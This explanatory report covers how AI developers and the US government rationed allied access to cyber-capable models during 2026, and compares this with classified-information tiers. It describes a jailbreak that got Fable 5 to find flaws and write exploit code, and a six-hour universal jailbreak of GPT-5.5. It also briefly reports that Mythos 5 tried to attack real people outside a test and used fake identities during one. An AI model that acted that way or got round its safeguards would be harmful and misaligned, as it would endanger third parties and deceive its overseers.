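# Tiered allied access to AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities

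## What is being shared, and why allies want it

A cyber-capable model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can find or exploit flaws in software at least as well as a skilled human specialist. A few companies, mostly American, build the strongest ones. A hospital can use such a model to find and fix flaws in its network, but a criminal can use it to break in, so the companies give the full version only to users they have checked. The government whose law binds the companies has a say in who those users are. Within this system, tiered allied access gives allied governments, and organizations such as banks and power companies in allied countries, different forms of the model on different conditions, depending on how far the supplier trusts them and what they mean to do with it.

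All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider make the program do what its owner never intended, such as reveal passwords or run the outsider's commands. Such a mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, and a working method of abusing it is an exploit. A patch is the maker's repair. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to repair. Until a patch exists, a zero-day exploit can work even against an owner who installs every update on time.

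### What the models can do at the end of 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that can be attacked safely. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results from its hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to discover, and it followed many practices that defenders recommend.

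OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The best result AISI reported in the spring came from Claude Mythos Preview, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It completed two ranges that imitated small, undefended networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, and the testers had already given it initial access.

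Zero Energy was still easier for the model to attack than a real company would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of monitoring probably matters most. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or slipping past defenses, it scored 52%, compared with the older model's 51%. These results suggest that OpenAI's models have become much better at breaking into networks with almost no improvement in avoiding detection.

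For zero-days, as opposed to networks, the main source is the developer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into exploits without a person guiding each step. In a test using 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the model found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also built an exploit that ran commands on the host computer as soon as a browser opened a malicious file. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless "hardened" meant different things in each.

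Anthropic's newest release of this kind is Claude Mythos 5.2, from November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 about two months earlier. On CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalog of known flaws, the score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%. The table with these scores also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, but the two companies' scores are based on different tasks and can't be used to rank them.

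### One skill, two uses

A defender must find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real and deserves attention before many others. An attacker takes the same two steps, then breaks in instead of writing a patch. The technology is therefore dual-use, and a filter that checks only the request often cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker.

The overlap is already visible in ordinary crime. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software written for red teaming, in which an organization hires friendly specialists to attack it and report what they find. They combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

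Defenders gain from all this too, but the NCSC expects attacks to increase. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, has said that AI helps software makers find and repair flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his example of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, whose maintainers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. In the same speech, Horne warned that Britain could soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, also expects more AI-enabled attacks, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026)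 set out that view in September, when patches had reached record numbers but attacks had not yet risen comparably. The marked rise that the NCSC reported in late November fits both warnings. It also suggests that much of what allies need is the dull work of repairing old weaknesses very quickly, and a partner may not need a model that writes exploits for a good part of that work.

### Four things a partner might receive

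A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without asking the developer. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses dangerous requests, and others are automated filters outside them that read the traffic and step in. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes filters that caught risky questions and had a weaker model answer them instead. Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation describes the two as "sharing identical model weights", so the safeguards can be the only difference between a public product and a restricted one.

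Users can bypass a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets the model to answer what it should refuse. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried against GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the spring, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Newer models resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch the requests that the model fails to refuse.

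A partner that received the weights would have the whole model. It could run the model on its own sealed networks and use it on its most secret systems without showing its queries to a foreign company. It could also train the safeguards away, use the model to attack, or copy the weights for somebody else. The supplier could not reliably take the weights back. An agreement might require the partner to delete them, but the supplier would have no sure way to check that no copy survived, and the agreement would not bind anyone who stole them from the partner's computers.

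With hosted access to a permissive version, the model stays on computers that the developer or its government controls, and the partner sends it tasks remotely. The partner's specialists could search their own government's software for zero-days, write exploits to learn which ones are serious, and rehearse an attack on their own power grid. The host can log all of this and close the account, but closing it does not recover exploits the partner has already saved. The logs are also contentious. By default, Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from Mythos users for safety monitoring, which could give a foreign company a list of a defense ministry's weak points. Anthropic plans an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there.

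Hosted access to a safeguarded version gives the partner roughly what the public gets. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program, for any user. A partner could use it to check and repair a great deal of software, though Anthropic's deliberately overbroad filters would also block some harmless work. The host can end this access as easily as permissive access, and the partner should be left with fewer exploits when it does. The remaining danger is a jailbreak, which would give the user something close to permissive access until somebody notices.

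Finally, the partner might never use the model itself. The developer or an agency of its government would run it and share only the findings, such as a flaw in a program and a patch that should fix it. Anthropic's Claude Security is close to this arrangement. It scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and suggests patches for a person to review. The partner gets repairs but not the ability to find the next flaw itself. Findings cannot be recalled either, and a description of an unpatched flaw can help an attacker write an exploit, but the harm from a leak is limited to that flaw and fades as owners install the patch. The partner depends on someone else to choose which flaws to look for, and a government that also conducts cyberattacks has a motive to withhold the most useful ones.

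All of these choices matter less over time, because other developers catch up and some publish their weights. AISI estimated in July that the best open models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is consistent with that estimate. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, performed about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's model from June, although neither finished the hardest one. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and Moonshot cannot recall it. Refusing an ally the weights of a closed model therefore delays the spread of these capabilities by months. Delaying an ally's hosted access takes away the same months, when it could have patched its systems before attackers had equal tools.

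### Who decides

The developer holds the model's weights and runs its filters, so no one gets access without its cooperation. It wants to sell widely but does not want its model to contribute to a disaster. Anthropic compromised by releasing Fable to all users with safeguards and requiring organizations to apply for Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, then planned to open advanced cyber work to a few testers before a wider group of defenders. Policy researchers call this differential access, a term that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* applies to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for selected defenders. But one company's restrictions do not stop another from selling a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities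 overhyped?* (2026) relayed the skeptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic restricted Mythos.

The supplier state is the government with legal power over the developer, in most cases the United States. It can forbid exports, as it did with an order in June 2026. It can also use the models to find flaws in its own systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports what testing with Mythos found. The supplier state has conflicting interests in sharing the models with allies. Each foreign user gives rivals another route by which they might reach the model, but American secrets and forces also depend on allied networks, and a rival could get in through a poorly defended ally.

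The partner mostly wants protection. The British government expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the agency's response to the Zero Energy result, told every organization that its risks had changed. Britain is already better placed than most because AISI handles unreleased American models with the safeguards off, but this access is for testing the models, and testing them doesn't repair hospital networks. A partner that builds its defenses around a foreign model will also want some assurance that the model will still be available next month, and will not want to have to disclose its weaknesses to get access.

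### Secrets among allies

Governments have long dealt with a related problem in sharing classified information, which they protect by law because its disclosure would harm national security. Officials grade this information by the harm they expect, in the United States as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A reader needs a clearance, which follows a background check, and a reason to see the particular item. The two most relevant alliances are the Five Eyes and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have shared intercepted communications since the years after the Second World War. NATO is a military alliance of 32 North American and European countries that promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Australia and New Zealand are not members. An "ally"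 of the United States may therefore be one of four very close partners or one of several dozen looser ones.

The Five Eyes already agree on the danger. In June they warned that AI would transform both attack and defense in cyberspace, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months", as Martin reported. Their practices for sharing secrets are the obvious place to look for rules, but leaking a classified report exposes a fixed set of facts, while whoever controls a cyber-capable model can keep using it to produce new exploits. The developer and the supplier state therefore need a way to let allies defend themselves without spreading the means of attack.

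## How allies gained, lost and regained access in 2026

### Project Glasswing

The AI company Anthropic made the first attempt at controlled sharing on April 7, when it announced Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, the earliest of its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, all based in the United States. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, but Anthropic did not name them.

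As the model's owner, Anthropic chose the members, and it also discussed the model's abilities with US officials. It wanted defenders to fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other developers to catch up before long. It offered members up to $100 million in free use. The announcement was vague about governments. Anthropic said that governments "across the world" had essential roles to play, but the officials it offered to assist were "local, state, and federal representatives", meaning American officials.

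Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate the model at the start, while EU institutions openly demanded access and had to wait, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. The new members included power, water, health care and communications companies, along with vendors whose code many governments use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because of the damage an attack could do. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic had worked on the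 expansion for several weeks with existing members, the security industry and the US government.

Anthropic would not say which countries these were. According to IDM, an Australian trade publication, the Financial Times listed three of the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada and New Zealand), eight European countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and India, Japan and South Korea. If the list is right, not all of the countries were American allies. Switzerland is neutral, and India has no mutual defense treaty with the United States. The members were organizations, mostly companies, so a country's place on the list did not mean that its government had access to the model.

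The EU also seemed close to gaining access. Anthropic promised access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in about the second week of June, judging by the dates in Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

On the day Anthropic enlarged Glasswing, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a process for models with advanced cyber abilities. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect secret American networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

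The agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

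Developers may decline all of this, because the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The 30-day period is a compromise. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump had refused to sign a nearly identical text with a 90-day period less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. The firm also doubted that the process would stay voluntary in practice, since officials could use the early review to win concessions from developers.

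The order does not define "trusted partners". The users it describes are domestic, from federal agencies to small banks and rural hospitals, and it does not mention foreign governments. An ally reading it in June could learn that the US government might get access first, and for how long, but not whether the ally would get access afterwards.

### The export order of June 12

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to users who already had Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The US government and Britain's AISI had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

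Then researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around those safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic inferred from conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the reason.

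A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce runs most American export controls, which govern what goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreigners. A guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), a weak source on law, identifies the document as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular item, without first publishing a rule that applies to everyone. Later reports that Commerce "dropped the licence requirement" fit that description. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called it the first known American use of export controls in this way.

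Executive Order 14409, then ten days old, did not prevent Commerce from using one of its existing legal powers. The order's promise of no mandatory licensing means only that the order itself creates no such requirement, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law.

The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This scope is normal in export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States much like sending it abroad. But it was unworkable for an online service with hundreds of millions of users, because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could obey only by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, and it did so the same day. Allied users got no warning,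 and no official had to decide whether any particular ally was a risk.

Anthropic complied but argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the results of these tests. The government's letter gave no comparable technical account, so the public case for the order rests on the fact that the safeguards had failed at all.

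The shutdown covered only the models Commerce had named, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's other models stayed available. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some organizations still had the older Mythos Preview. The industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they did. Both are American, but Constantin attributes their continued access to the wording of the export rule, not to any ranking of users.

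The order left ENISA without access, but sources differ on whether the agency already had it. Constantin reports that the order cut ENISA off, while Nieuws.nl reports that Anthropic had promised access but not yet provided it. The accounts could both be true if the order blocked access that ENISA was about to receive, which would also explain why the EU complained of delay and not of interrupted work.

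The order also restricted access within the US government. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of them said some analysts had received notice on a Friday. The agency's red teams reportedly lost access too. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that these teams' authority to use Mythos had come through Glasswing, so they depended on the same private program as a bank or a software company. Defense One's other source thought the NSA could still use earlier versions under older arrangements. All of these sources are unnamed, and their accounts don't establish how much work the agency lost.

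### The return in two stages

Anthropic's executives spent the next two weeks negotiating with the administration. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes the letter. The letter left the ban on Fable 5 unchanged.

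Anthropic described the approved group as a small set of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and later specified that they were US organizations. The version with fewer safeguards thus came back first, for government-approved users, while the public version stayed off. Lutnick's phrase echoed the executive order's "trusted partners", which was still undefined, and in this first use it covered only US organizations.

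On the same Friday, OpenAI said it would preview its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the US government had approved, before a wider release in the following weeks. The administration had requested this but had not issued an export order. Washington had now limited access to two companies' models in one month, the first through a binding letter.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. It dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His use of "approve" contrasts with the executive order, which had disclaimed any approval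 requirement four weeks earlier.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, so that the agencies could run their own tests before a broad release. It would also notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

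Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organizations approved on June 26, and said it was still coordinating with the government to include Glasswing's other American members and its international ones. Although the formal barrier was gone, Glasswing members in allied countries were still waiting for access, with no published criteria or date.

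Government testers in Britain had better access. AISI was running cyber evaluations on Mythos 5 in July, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The report concerns an incident in which the model tried to attack real people outside the test.

### A summit and an unpublished framework

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the controls ended. Allies could have used the summit to agree on who gets which models, but an official told Politico beforehand that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber matters only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, expected talks on the sidelines, because allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. The US State Department's cyber bureau, which was reorganizing, was not sending anyone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned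 to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access. A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities" but did not say how allies would get them.

The executive order's 60-day period ended on August 1. The agencies completed the voluntary framework, and White House staff went through it with invited companies, but the administration decided not to publish it. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies will see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). It remained unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

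The order did not require publication, and it had made the tests themselves classified from the start. As a result, an allied government that wanted early access could not read the conditions it would have to meet and had to ask a developer or an American official about them.

Anthropic also widened access that month by starting to offer Mythos 5's cyber abilities through security companies' products and its own code scanner, Claude Security, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for people who repair open-source software. ThaiCERT is a national cyber response team, and its decision to pass on the news hints at the demand outside the original membership.

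### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and gave it only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Britain's AISI was not among the testers. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that comparable American bodies had the model. AISI had no legal claim to it, and developers have let the institute test their models voluntarily since it was founded in 2023.

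Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In July, AISI had found that Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cyber test, which invited speculation that the company was retaliating. Anthropic has not linked its decision to the finding, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

The EU, by contrast, gained access in the same days. On September 10, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes the long negotiations that led to this, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports the three-month wait. By then Anthropic had a slightly more powerful model, Mythos 5.1, which was nine days old and remained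 closed to ENISA. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A more likely explanation for Britain's exclusion emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before the story appeared.

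The request had no stated legal force. A senior administration official said that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. Asked to justify the order of testing, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with AISI helping to test Fable 5 before its release in June, unless the policy only required Americans to go first. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. If the request reached the company before September 1, it would explain the missing access to Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would comment.

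On October 11, less than three weeks after the request became public, The Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn it, again without a public announcement, and that American developers could once more give AISI early access without going against the White House's wishes. Reuters reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, are consistent with a real reversal, at least for OpenAI.

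### Who has access in December

Access to Anthropic's permissive models no longer requires an invitation. On October 6, the company reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, moved existing Glasswing members to the highest, and opened all three to applications. Every level includes Mythos 5.1 and, since November, Mythos 5.2. A security team in an allied country can therefore apply for the newest model without first persuading its government to negotiate for it.

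Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does not reserve any level of access for Americans. Applicants can prove their identity with a passport or national identity card. A government red team must, among other things, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for ordinary defensive work within two days and on those for professional attack testing within two weeks, though high demand has slowed decisions on attack testing.

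Anthropic still reviews every application for the highest level of access "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target response time. That level covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that move money between banks. A Dutch hospital's security staff could get Mythos 5.2 on Anthropic's decision alone, while a Dutch team rehearsing an attack on the national grid might need access that American officials help review. The program's terms let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

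Public bodies' access depends on the developer. AISI has worked with OpenAI's latest model, and ENISA has had GPT-6 Astra since September. It is unclear whether either body has Mythos 5.2. The last Anthropic model that ENISA is confirmed to have had is Mythos 5, which is now two versions behind.

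## Dividing access into tiers

Anthropic's three levels of access follow a pattern that governments have long used for secrets. Governments grade both the material and the people, and allow access only where the grades match. They have had much more time than Anthropic to learn how this system fails.

### Levels and compartments

President Barack Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 bases each US classification level on the harm that officials could reasonably expect if the information got out. The threshold is damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who first classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official with significant doubt about the right level must choose the lower one.

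A reader with a clearance also needs an official reason to see the particular item, a condition called need-to-know. Compartments formalize this condition, and each requires its own approval. American intelligence agencies use them for material that could expose a source or method, such as intercepted messages. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance but no approval for a compartment can't read even its Secret papers.

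Allies classify information differently, so they need a table of equivalent levels. NATO's levels are COSMIC TOP SECRET, NATO SECRET, NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO RESTRICTED. The top three correspond to the American levels and have similar definitions. NATO RESTRICTED covers information whose disclosure would merely be detrimental to the alliance's interests or effectiveness, and the United States has no such level. Britain abolished both Confidential and Restricted in 2014 and generally protects an ally's Confidential papers as if they were Secret. Such mismatches do little harm as long as the recipient applies the stricter protection. The table only sets how well a country must protect an item, while separate release markings determine which countries may have it.

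### The rule for comparing labels

In the early 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organization MITRE, turned this practice into mathematics for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to be able to share a computer safely. In their model a label is a pair (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of compartments. A reader may see an item only if

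L(reader) ≥ L(item) and C(item) ⊆ C(reader).

The reader's level must be at least as high as the item's, and the reader must hold every compartment the item belongs to.

For example, a hypothetical compartment called GRID could cover weaknesses in power networks, and another called INTERCEPT could cover foreign communications. A list of unpatched flaws in the software that controls a power grid would belong in GRID, and an intercepted order to attack a power company would belong in INTERCEPT.

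| Reader | Reader's label | List of flaws: (Secret, {GRID}) | Intercepted order: (Top Secret, {INTERCEPT}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | (Secret, {GRID}) | Yes | No, level too low and INTERCEPT missing |
| Analyst | (Top Secret, {INTERCEPT}) | No, GRID missing | Yes |
| Coordinator | (Top Secret, {GRID, INTERCEPT}) | Yes | Yes |

The analyst has a higher clearance than the engineer but can't read the engineer's list. Only the coordinator can see that somebody plans to attack a system with known flaws. If the coordinator writes a memo combining the two items, it takes the higher level and both compartments, (Top Secret, {GRID, INTERCEPT}), so neither the engineer nor the analyst may read it. Following the rule therefore keeps the warning from the person who could fix the flaws.

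### Information held back, and too many readers

The 9/11 Commission found failures much like this one. The CIA knew in early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, had a US visa, but did not have him put on a watchlist until August 2001. The FBI then began looking for him, but an FBI analyst told an agent on a related criminal case that the agent could not join the search because the information had come through intelligence channels. The commission concluded that the people involved had misunderstood the rules, which would have let the agent take part.

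The commission's 2004 report put much of the blame on incentives. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much but almost nothing for sharing too little. The commission wanted agencies to keep sources separate and write up intelligence in the most shareable form that was still useful, so that more people could read at least some version.

The same incentives lead to over-classification, which means giving information a higher level than the likely damage justifies, or classifying it when it should be public. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, guessed under questioning by a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of all classified information was over-classified. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the American system, counted about 95 million decisions in fiscal year 2012 in which staff carried existing classified information into new documents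 or messages, too many for anyone to have weighed the expected damage carefully in most cases.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 5.15 million people eligible for access to classified information in October 2013, about 1.4 million of whom had no current access. The total was still about 4.2 million in October 2019. Over-classification probably adds to these numbers, because more people need a clearance to do routine work. A clearance is then a weaker sign that an agency can trust someone, and an insider such as Chelsea Manning or Jack Teixeira can reach far more information than the job requires.

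### How AI companies grade access

AI companies divide access by how readily a model will help. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels in the company's program as of May and compares how different levels handled the same request. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to check that a patch worked. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice target. When the user then asked it to try the exploit on a live website, the Trusted Access version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and tested it on a practice system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it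 to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above the standard one. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Red is for authorized attack testing. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of November, the access each tier gives depends on the model.

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
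| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A bank with only Blue approval gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the general public. An organization needs approval for GPT-6 Cyber on top of Red approval, so that model works like a compartment. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and a commercial contract does not guarantee anyone access.

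Anthropic divides access by type of work. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most cyber work, and each tier of the program removes some of those blocks on the same set of models. Defense Access, which is open to individuals, covers tasks such as investigating a break-in or checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorized attack testing, and is open only to organizations, with at most 75 users each. Specialized Access is for attack tests on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques, with at most 25 users. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data, or denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it.

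Applicants for the top tier, Specialized Access, must also show that they need it. Anthropic asks them to list what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify an organization. Within an approved organization, Anthropic recommends Specialized Access only for the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and no special access for staff who do no security work.

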